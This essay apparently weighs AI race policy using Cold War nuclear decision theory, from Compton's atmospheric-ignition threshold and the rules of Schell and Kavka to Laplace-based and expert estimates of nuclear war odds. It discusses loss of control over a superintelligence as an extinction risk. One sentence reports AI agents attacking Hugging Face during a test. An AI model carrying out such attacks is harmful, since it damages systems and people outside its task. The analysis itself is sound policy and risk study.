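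Bostrom's definition counts a harm as terminal if it reduces humanity's potential both permanently and drastically. His 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive totalitarian regime that rules the world, and a misguided world government that permanently halts technological progress. A brutal empire that lasted only a decade would not qualify, nor would a permanent government that kept the peace and otherwise left people free to change their laws, beliefs and ways of life. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a winner might choose not to interfere much with other states.

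Some cases between these examples are hard to classify. A winner might provide comfort and safety for everyone while forbidding any change to its values. Martin counts a stable, non-totalitarian order with merely acceptable values among futures that are much worse than they could have been, separate from his totalitarian category. Perhaps few people living under such an order would feel oppressed. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be terminal only if the futures it prevented made up most of what humanity could have become, and people with different ideals would disagree about that.

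Efforts to stop the race could also lead to this kind of rule. Governments might have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres to enforce a lasting ban on superintelligence once algorithms had improved. Martin considers a case in which surveillance needed to prevent the misuse of AI gradually expands, and a temporary surveillance state becomes permanent. An agreement strict enough to end the competition would therefore need to limit its own inspectors and allow later generations to change it.

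## How Cold War writers chose without knowing the odds, and whether their rules fit AI

Governments deciding whether to race for advanced AI have to weigh the risk of losing control of it against the risk of living under a rival that built it first, and nobody can give reliable odds for either. Cold War writers faced a similar choice, because keeping nuclear weapons risked nuclear war and giving them up risked Soviet domination. Several proposed ways to choose without reliable odds. American physicists had faced a version of the problem earlier, when they asked whether their first bomb might end the world.

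### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

An atomic explosion is hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, worried that nitrogen in the air might fuse, heat the air around it and spread the reaction across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer visited Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, in Michigan to discuss the question. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, though most histories put it a year earlier.

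Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In a 1959 article, Buck wrote that he had decided to go on only if the calculated chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive when he made that decision, so a three-in-a-million risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

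The physicists compared how fast a region of hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin did the detailed calculation, and wherever the physics was uncertain they chose the assumption that made a self-sustaining reaction more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that far, and another kind of energy loss would have stopped the reaction anyway. They recommended further work all the same, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. The Institute of Physics PAS, in Warsaw, dates their report to April 1946, nine months after the first atomic test.

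Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's original estimate much earlier. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Decades later he called it impossible, and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been a three-in-a-million chance. Nautilus doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The threshold is therefore better evidence of how people later thought about such a decision than of how the physicists made it.

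Meeting a limit of three in a million also requires great confidence in the calculation itself. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of ignition if it does, that possibility alone contributes a risk of ten in a million, more than three times the limit. Physicists at the same laboratory made a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

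Compton and Oppenheimer kept working on the bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. The Americans had investigated the bomb's physical danger with great care, but Germany had mostly given up by 1942, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

### Schell's refusal to gamble

Nobody could calculate the chance of nuclear war the way Teller's group had calculated how hot air cools. Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, thought the exact chance should not matter. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), he conceded that extinction was far from certain, since a war might never happen, the combatants might hold weapons back, and the natural world might prove resilient. But he considered the stake infinite in human terms, and wrote that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people had no right to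 gamble, and had to act as though they knew that using nuclear weapons would end the species.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so a 1% chance is as bad as a 50% chance. This captures Schell's moral point, but it can't be used to compare policies, because every realistic policy leaves some chance of extinction. Even a disarmed world could rearm in a crisis. A usable version of his rule would be to choose the policy with the lowest chance of extinction, regardless of its other consequences. A government that followed this rule would choose a policy that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, even if foreign rule were certain to follow.

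Some readers took the book as a case for abolishing nuclear weapons immediately. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) knew several people who said it had persuaded them, but he suspected they had already leaned that way. He still saw value in describing the worst that might happen, even if it was far from probable, as George Orwell had done in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Brian Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, separated Schell's claim that nuclear war could well cause extinction from his claim that extinction would be immeasurably worse than any smaller massacre. The first claim has held up less well. Martin had argued in 1982 that it had little scientific basis, and suggested that people might exaggerate the danger to justify doing nothing about it. James Scouras, in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, also says that people carelessly call nuclear war existential.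 Schell could reply that he needed only the possibility of extinction. That reply protects his argument from almost any evidence, but it also weakens the argument, because many other activities might conceivably cause extinction too.

Schell's claim that extinction is especially bad does not depend on the science of nuclear war. He asked readers to imagine a substance that sterilised everyone on Earth but otherwise left them unharmed, so that the species would end without anyone dying early. He concluded that extinction involves two losses, the deaths of everyone alive and the cancellation of all later generations.

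### Counting people who would never be born

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Carl Sagan estimated how many people would never be born if humanity died out. He assumed that humanity could otherwise last ten million years, roughly the lifespan of a successful species, with a steady population and lives of about 100 years. That would mean 100,000 more generations of about 5 billion people each, or some 500 trillion people. By this measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed 500 million, so a one in a million chance of extinction would be as serious as the certainty of such a war.

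Sagan's figure depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If some other disaster had a constant 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years. The future would then hold about 50 billion people instead of 500 trillion. Adding the 5 billion people alive at the time makes extinction about 110 times as bad as a war that killed 500 million. Someone who thinks humanity faces many severe dangers therefore has less reason to treat any one of them as a million times worse than a great war, unless those dangers will soon decline. David Thorstad has made this point about existential risks in general.

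Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without Sagan's numbers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth could stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the last 1% might prevent nearly all of human history. He thought this mattered both to people who wanted the greatest total happiness and to those who cared more about science, art and moral progress.

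Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. In the basic version, only about a quarter of the British participants thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half judged the second step to be the greater one. This supports Schell's suspicion that thinking about billions of deaths distracts people from the loss of later generations, but it does not show which judgement is right.

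Parfit's argument also assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually recover. If they could never rebuild, the war would destroy most of the future that extinction would. His comparison therefore gives strong reasons to avoid permanent losses in general, including permanent tyranny, which Cold War writers often treated as the lesser danger.

### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

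In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered whether a superpower should keep its nuclear deterrent. Keeping it risked nuclear war, while giving it up brought a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the other superpower. He assumed that people could rank the two disasters by likelihood and by severity but could not put trustworthy numbers on either.

Standard decision methods work badly here. A government cannot calculate expected losses without probabilities. Another method, called maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would favour disarmament, because foreign rule is better than nuclear war. But maximin ignores likelihood, so it would recommend disarmament even if deterrence was almost certain to keep the peace and disarmament was almost certain to bring foreign rule.

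Kavka instead proposed a disaster avoidance principle, which tells someone in this position to choose the option that makes a disaster of either kind least likely. He judged domination after disarmament more likely than war under deterrence, so the principle favoured keeping the deterrent. The principle is most plausible when both outcomes are so bad that the difference between them matters less than avoiding both. If one outcome is a thousand times worse than the other, minimising the total chance of disaster looks reckless.

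Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), also explained why such calculations should count. He thought moral rules normally limit what people may do to achieve good results. But when an extremely large number of lives depended on a choice, he let the results override those rules, even if nobody could calculate the results reliably. He allowed this only to prevent great harm and serious injustice, so a government could not wrong people merely to gain some benefit.

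Douglas Lackey argued for disarmament in *Missiles and Morals* (1982), which compared nuclear policies by their expected harm. He thought a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States would be much less destructive than a nuclear war between two armed powers, and that the Soviet Union would have little reason to attack. Disarmament therefore seemed safer to him, even though it would increase Soviet power. Kavka replied that Lackey had underestimated what an armed superpower might do to an unarmed one.

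Robert Goodin rejected the use of odds more firmly in *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985). He thought it was wrong to gamble on a nuclear war without knowing the odds, and that policy should depend on what was possible rather than what was likely. He argued that deterrence could make a war between two nuclear powers unlikely, but disarmament by one of them would make it impossible.

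Lackey and Kavka both needed to know how well deterrence worked, and the historical record does not settle that. Sharon Weiner (2023) describes two explanations for why the Cold War's false alarms ended safely. One is that technical safeguards worked and leaders chose restraint. The other, which she takes from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, is luck. If it was mostly luck, Kavka had less reason to be confident that war was the less likely disaster.

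His ranking also depends on the period he had in mind. Suppose disarmament brings a single 30% chance of domination, while deterrence brings a 0.5% chance of nuclear war every year. Over ten years the chance of war is only about 5%, so Kavka's rule favours deterrence. After about 71 years the two chances are equal, and over a century the chance of war is 39%. Rendall worries that the risk from deterrence accumulates in this way, but The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* points out that yearly risks are not independent. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, made war less likely in 1963.

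### When racing has the lower expected loss

Jeff McMahan (1986) pointed out that the debate about whether it was better to be "red or dead" greatly oversimplified the decision. Each policy changed the chances of both Soviet rule and nuclear war, rather than offering a plain choice between them. AI policies likewise change the chances of more than one bad outcome.

To compare the policies, let *d* be a state's chance of domination by a rival and *e* the chance of human extinction through loss of control. Count domination as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of *k*, so *k* is how many times worse extinction is. If only one of the two can happen, the expected loss from a policy is

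*d* + *ke*.

Write R for racing and H for holding back. Racing has the lower expected loss when

*d*ᴿ + *ke*ᴿ < *d*ᴴ + *ke*ᴴ,

which rearranges to

*d*ᴴ − *d*ᴿ > *k*(*e*ᴿ − *e*ᴴ).

Racing is better if it reduces the chance of domination by more than *k* times the amount it raises the chance of extinction. This condition leaves out money, smaller accidents and the chance that the race itself starts a war, all of which would usually count against racing. It also leaves out any benefit that either side might gain from advanced AI.

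The table applies this to two imaginary cases, with *k* set first at 5 and then at 100. In Case A, racing gives strong protection against a rival and adds a small risk of losing control. In Case B, it gives little protection and adds a large risk.

| | Case A, race | Case A, hold back | Case B, race | Case B, hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of domination | 10% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction | 3% | 1% | 12% | 2% |
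| Chance of either | 13% | 31% | 20% | 12% |
| Expected loss if *k* = 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss if *k* = 100 | 3.10 | 1.30 | 12.08 | 2.10 |

In Case A, racing lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by 2, so it is the better choice if extinction is less than ten times as bad as domination. In Case B, racing lowers the chance of domination by 2 points and raises the chance of extinction by 10, so it is better only if domination is more than five times as bad as extinction.

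Under the usable form of Schell's rule, the right choice in both cases is to hold back, because racing raises the chance of extinction. Under Kavka's rule, the right choice is to race in Case A, because racing lowers the total chance of disaster from 31% to 13%, and to hold back in Case B. Kavka's rule counts both disasters equally, so it gives the same answer as the condition with *k* set at 1, while Schell's gives the same answer as the condition with *k* set at infinity. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much worse extinction would be than domination.

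Kavka's rule is harder to use here than in his original problem. He had to compare only the risk of war under deterrence with the risk of domination after disarmament. With AI, both dangers are present whether or not a government races. A government that knows racing makes extinction more likely and domination less likely would still have to know which change is larger to tell whether the total risk goes up or down, and experts have no agreed answer.

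### How much worse than domination is extinction?

A simple formula shows what *k* depends on. Suppose humanity would otherwise last *F* years with a steady population, and that a rival's rule would last *T* years and remove a share *s* of what makes life worth living. If every year of human life counts equally, then

*k* = *F* / (*sT*).

If humanity would otherwise last Sagan's ten million years, and a century of rule makes lives half as good, *k* is 200,000. If that rule instead lasts as long as humanity does, *k* is only 2. Extinction is then still worse, but a government with the figures in Case A should race.

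Even a modest chance of permanent rule lowers *k* considerably. If domination has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 10% chance of lasting forever, its expected harm is large enough to bring *k* down to about 20. A person's view of racing may therefore depend mostly on whether they think AI could make a regime last, and there is little evidence on that question. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, *s* would be above 1, and permanent domination would be worse than extinction.

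Compton's reported limit also implies a value for *k*. Suppose he thought the bomb would lower the chance of a Nazi victory by 3 percentage points. Refusing to accept a chance of ignition above three in a million would then mean treating the end of the world as 10,000 times worse than Nazi rule. That ratio makes sense if he expected Nazi rule to end eventually, but it would be harder to defend if he expected it to be permanent.

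### Building a danger instead of threatening with it

A nuclear deterrent is meant to work without anyone firing it. Kavka noted that this makes the intention behind it odd, because a country forms the intention to retaliate so that it will never have to. He used this to argue that it could be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. The benefit comes from other people's belief in the threat, and most of the harm comes only if the threat fails.

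Advanced AI could do harm as soon as a developer built and ran it, even if no government had decided to use it as a weapon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A promise not to use such a system first would therefore give little protection, and Kavka's defence of intentions does not justify building one. A state might deter rivals by making them believe it had a superintelligence, but that belief would be hard to sustain for long without building one.

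The ignition problem is a closer match in this respect, because the first test would itself have been the dangerous act. But Teller and his colleagues could compare known energy losses with a deliberately overestimated energy gain. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a new system will behave when it becomes more capable than the people checking it. The atmosphere was also the same for every later test, whereas each new AI system can bring a new danger, so passing one test is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

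### When a rival's accident kills everyone

A country could rule out a war between two nuclear powers by giving up its own nuclear weapons. This was central to Goodin's argument, but it does not carry over to AI. If one state stops building superintelligence and its rival continues, the rival can still lose control of its system, which could then kill everyone, so a state cannot be certain of preventing catastrophe by stopping alone.

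It can even make racing look sensible to each state when racing is bad for both. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if two states race, 8% if only one does, and zero if neither does. Suppose also that joining a race already under way lowers a state's chance of being dominated from 50% to 25%, and that extinction is ten times as bad as being dominated. Joining raises the chance of extinction by 2 points, which is as bad as a 20-point rise in the chance of being dominated. But it lowers that chance by 25 points, so the state should race. Yet both states would have been much safer if neither had begun, and a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to start.

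*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem between firms. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss after accounting for the risk. Making the shared catastrophe worse enlarges this region, because a firm has little reason to stay out of the race if doing so would barely reduce the chance of disaster. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, and argues that each will race because it regards defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe.

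This conclusion is too strong for the actual competition. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that one side's choice has little effect on the total danger, and neither is certain. If China is not racing to build AGI, American restraint might keep it from starting, and would then reduce the danger much more than in the example. The United States also has many of the most advanced developers, so a pause there would remove much of the immediate risk. A country far behind the leaders has less influence over the danger, though it would also gain less by racing.

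In the same model, two policies can close the suicide region. One makes developers liable for twice the catastrophic loss they cause, and the other shares the winner's prize through agreements known as windfall clauses. Liability could work between firms if they had to put up money or insurance beforehand, since nobody could collect damages after extinction. No court could impose it on China or the United States. Sharing the prize looks more useful between states, because a believable promise not to dominate the loser would make losing less frightening. In the condition for racing, such a promise would lower the harm of domination and so raise *k*. But the winner could later break its promise, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

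### A race that might end

Nuclear deterrence has no end point. Two states that deter each other this year must do so again next year, so the risk accumulates. But an AI race might end if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage. The Lowy Institute describes the nuclear equilibrium as a stalemate and AGI as a sprint.

Racing, unlike deterrence, appeals to states because they might win. A state might accept a high risk for a few years to escape a lower risk that would otherwise continue for centuries. If the winner could control its AI and prevent others from building dangerous systems, this trade could reduce the total chance of extinction. But winning would not make an unsafe system safe, and the winner might have to keep several generations of AI under control. A race without a clear winner would bring both risks, because hurried development would be followed by a long and unstable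 rivalry.

States can also choose a policy between racing and letting a rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps together with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits people expect from racing, with much less risk. Suppose an agreement in Case A left a 15% chance of domination and a 1% chance of extinction. It would be better than holding back alone, and better than racing if extinction was more than two and a half times as bad as domination. These figures only show what such an agreement would have to achieve, not whether inspectors could enforce it.

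### Extreme stakes can support either choice

Someone with different beliefs can use Schell's reasoning to argue that a country must race, even though the reasoning seems to require restraint. Suppose an official thinks that a careless rival is likely to build a superintelligence and lose control of it, and that a more careful country could prevent this by getting there first. The official would conclude that racing lowers the chance of extinction and, because the stake is infinite, that the country must race however expensive or aggressive that is. Schell's argument does not show whether the official's beliefs are correct.

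The same problem arises with a very large finite stake. If extinction is a million times worse than domination, and racing lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points, then racing is wrong if it raises the chance of extinction by more than one in five million, and right if it lowers that chance at all. A larger stake makes the decision more important, but it doesn't make the right choice clearer, because no one can measure the effect of an AI policy that precisely, and people who have thought carefully about it disagree even about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

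Some people would also put an infinite value on avoiding permanent tyranny, which is roughly the view expressed by "Better dead than red." Both policies then carry an infinite expected loss, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected losses. Schell's answer was that living people can still resist a tyranny, while extinction ends every human purpose. This is persuasive about the tyrannies he knew, but less so about a regime that AI had made impossible to overthrow.

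A more general problem with precautionary rules is that a rule that always prefers the lower chance of catastrophe will give up any other benefit for a tiny reduction in risk. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends proofs by the philosopher Martin Peterson that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other reasonable standards of choice. The conflict remains even when nobody knows the probabilities, although defenders of precaution had hoped it would disappear in that case. "Avoid the worst" therefore cannot be a government's only rule, though this is no reason to ignore unlikely catastrophes.

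When the possible loss is enormous and experts disagree about whether racing makes it more or less likely, it is still very valuable to learn more before deciding. A short delay that allowed better tests of AI systems, or a better understanding of a rival's plans, could be worthwhile even for a government that later decided to race. The Manhattan Project's physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, though they had much less reason to investigate than AI developers now have. But they did not investigate Germany's progress as thoroughly, and a government can make the same mistake with AI.

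### The harm in between

All these rules divide the future into a few clear outcomes, and some researchers think nuclear history shows that this is dangerous. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack responded to a public statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argued that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack repeats the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. They preferred a comparison with nuclear winter, in which disruption spreads through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways. They cited disinformation, political polarisation and fabricated media as examples of damage already under way.

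The criticism applies well to Schell, whose rule leaves no reason to compare one nuclear war with another. Kahn had complained about the same mistake. With AI, this attitude would give no credit to a policy that made smaller failures easier to contain but left the chance of extinction unchanged. The expected-loss method can include such policies by adding more outcomes, but each one needs its own estimates of probability and harm, which nobody has.

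The criticism is less convincing when applied to a superintelligence that humans could not correct. Nuclear damage varies because states can fire different numbers of weapons and stop at different points. People might be unable to stop an uncontrolled system partway, so intermediate outcomes could be less likely than in a nuclear war. Even then, many smaller failures would occur before such a system existed, and a government that learned from them would have better evidence for the larger decision.

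## How the odds of nuclear war were estimated, and what the methods offer for AI

Kavka's rule and the comparison of expected losses both depend on the odds of each disaster. Analysts have tried to estimate the odds of nuclear war by counting the years without one, studying near misses and asking experts. A fourth method adjusts any such estimate for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war run from about 0.02% to several per cent, and there is even less evidence to draw on when applying these methods to AI.

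### Counting the years without a war

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a limited record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in August 1949, and nobody has used one in war since then. Treating each of those 77 years as a trial gives a chance of 1/79, or about 1.3%, that someone will use one in war in the next year.

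The rule starts by assuming that every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *N* years without a war, a probability *p* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^*N*, so low values count for more than high ones. The weighted average is 1/(*N* + 2). The same weights give a 5% chance that the true probability is below 0.07% and a 5% chance that it is above 3.8%, which is more than fifty times as high.

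The width of the range matters for long forecasts. A fixed chance of 1/79 a year gives a 72% chance over a century. But averaging over all the probabilities that fit the record gives 100/178, or 56%, because many of them are low.

Laplace's starting assumption is also strange, since it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using 1/(*N* + *M* + 2), with *M* chosen to give a sensible answer before there is any record. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war is too short a record to settle disagreements about that starting estimate. An estimate of about one in 50 in 1949 means setting *M* at 50, which gives 0.8% today, while an estimate of one in 1,000 gives 0.09%.

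Starting the count in 1945 would include Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, calculate the resulting frequency as one nuclear war in 72 years, but they warn against using it as a forecast. The Second World War began before anyone had the bomb and ended when only one country did, so the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The frequency also doesn't reflect present politics or the occasions when a second nuclear war nearly happened.

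### Multiplying the steps of a near miss

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses Concorde to show how partial failures can reveal a danger before the full disaster happens. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. But no passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, so by its record it was the safest airliner in the world. The fatal crash that month began with a tyre failure that punctured a fuel tank.

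Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had applied the idea to nuclear war in 2008. He considered one route, a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, and multiplied four numbers:

yearly chance of war = *λ* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃.

Here *λ* is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, *P*₁ is the chance that one does, *P*₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and *P*₃ is the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible starting events in about 50 years, one of which became a crisis, so *λ* was 0.06 and *P*₁ was a third. He had no record from which to estimate *P*₂ and *P*₃, and let each range from 10% to 50%. He summarised the resulting chance of full-scale war as between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and regarded this as a lower bound because it left out every other route to war.

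Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two numbers too, because three events are a very small sample. This matters less than it seems, because the product of those two numbers is one crisis in 50 years, however many other events could have led to a crisis but didn't. Hellman later merged the two numbers into a single rate. The twenty-five-fold spread in his answer comes entirely from the two steps that have never happened.

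In the later chapter, Hellman put the risk at about 1% a year, meaning between a third of a per cent and 3%. He thought 10% was too high, because at that rate the chance of surviving the 66 years he counted is about one in a thousand. He also thought 0.1% was too low, because it would mean the world could rely on deterrence for about a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he expected at least one of them to end in nuclear war.

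Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches first. Their model follows the American warning procedure. A signal from one set of sensors prompts operators to hold a "missile display conference". If a second set agrees, they hold a "threat assessment conference", and if the evidence still looks convincing, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983 the American system produced between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. It produced two threat assessment conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four.

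No false alarm has ever led to a launch, so the last steps again had no failures to count. For these steps, the team used Laplace's starting assumption, that every probability was equally likely. If false alarms are rarer, officers have also handled fewer of them without a launch, so their estimated reliability is lower. Halving the number of false alarms therefore lowers the estimated risk by less than half.

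The team ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The average result was a 2% chance of war each year, the median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When the team assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. A constant 7% a year is hard to reconcile with history, because it would leave less than a 1% chance of reaching 2026 without a war.

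Baum and colleagues tried to model every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios, some in which a state knowingly strikes first and others in which it wrongly believes it is retaliating. They also collected 60 historical incidents but declined to calculate a probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. For example, some accounts say that a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and that a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him, but others say the submarine never came close to firing.

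One of the 60 incidents is the Second World War itself. None of the other 59 led to nuclear war, which puts a rough limit on how dangerous they were. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all 59 would be only about 5%. At 1% each, it would be 55%, so the record is quite consistent with a 1% risk per incident.

A near miss can also be evidence that safeguards work. In 1960 an American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*. The radar had detected the rising moon, and officers worked this out in time. An analyst who counts only the false alarm will estimate a higher chance of nuclear war than one who also counts the officers' correction.

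### Asking people who might know

The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it had been. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen quoted him as putting the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. The estimates may differ partly because Kennedy meant any war over Cuba, which might have stayed conventional, while Bundy meant a nuclear one. But American officials did not know at the time that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

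Hellman's lower limit depends on which of these men's estimates is right. If each major crisis has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, at least one of fifteen crises is almost certain to end that way. At Bundy's one in 100, the chance that at least one does is only 14%, and a yearly risk below 0.1% is quite believable.

Professional forecasters do not agree either. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports estimates from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million. Forecasters in another project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%.

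Hellman considered the same war far more dangerous. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years and was now pulling the trigger every year. If the earlier pace matches his previous estimate of a 1% risk per year, each pull carries a risk of about 15%, more than forty times the forecasters' estimate. Four such years without nuclear use are only weak evidence against his view, because the chance of that happening would still be about 52%.

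The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners. Researchers asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over about 20 years.

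We will learn little about which group was right by waiting until 2045. If no such war has happened by then, a forecaster who said 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance and one who said 5% will have given it 95%, so the result would favour the first forecast by only 99 to 95. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve quickly and often, so their records are good evidence of general judgement but weaker evidence of accuracy on rare events decades away.

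The main estimates refer to different events, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, from 1949 | Any nuclear attack in war | 1.3% (0.07% to 3.8%) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war by any route | About 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
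| Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

### Wars that nobody would survive to count

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to estimate its probability. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find no such war, whether the risk was small or large. Baum and colleagues, citing work by Milan Ćirković and others, say that accounting for this suggests a higher risk than the record alone would.

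How much higher the estimate is depends on what a person believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a war that would kill everyone is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of 77 years without such a war is 93% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. If survival is treated as ordinary evidence, the higher rate has only a 19% chance of being correct, and the average is about 0.45% a year. If survival counts as no evidence at all, both rates stay equally likely and the average is 1.05%, a little more than twice as high. If the higher rate were 10% instead of 2%, treating survival as ordinary evidence would almost rule it out, and ignoring survival would make the average about fifty times as high.

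Philosophers disagree about whether people should ignore their own survival when estimating past danger. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives an execution because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people alive in 2026 might treat their existence as evidence that the danger was low. One formal version of this view gives extra weight to theories on which people like us are more likely to exist. That extra weight exactly cancels the correction and returns the average to 0.45%.

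The dispute matters much less for nuclear war than for a superintelligence that could kill everyone. RAND's researchers judged that some people would most likely survive even the worst use of today's arsenals, and those survivors could record it. The long peace is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about nuclear war in general, though weaker evidence about any war that would leave almost no one alive.

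### When the calculation itself is wrong

Compton's reported limit of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere showed how easily a possible mistake can outweigh a very small calculated risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a general formula for the problem. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

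*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

An expert's report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In one example, the reported chance is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

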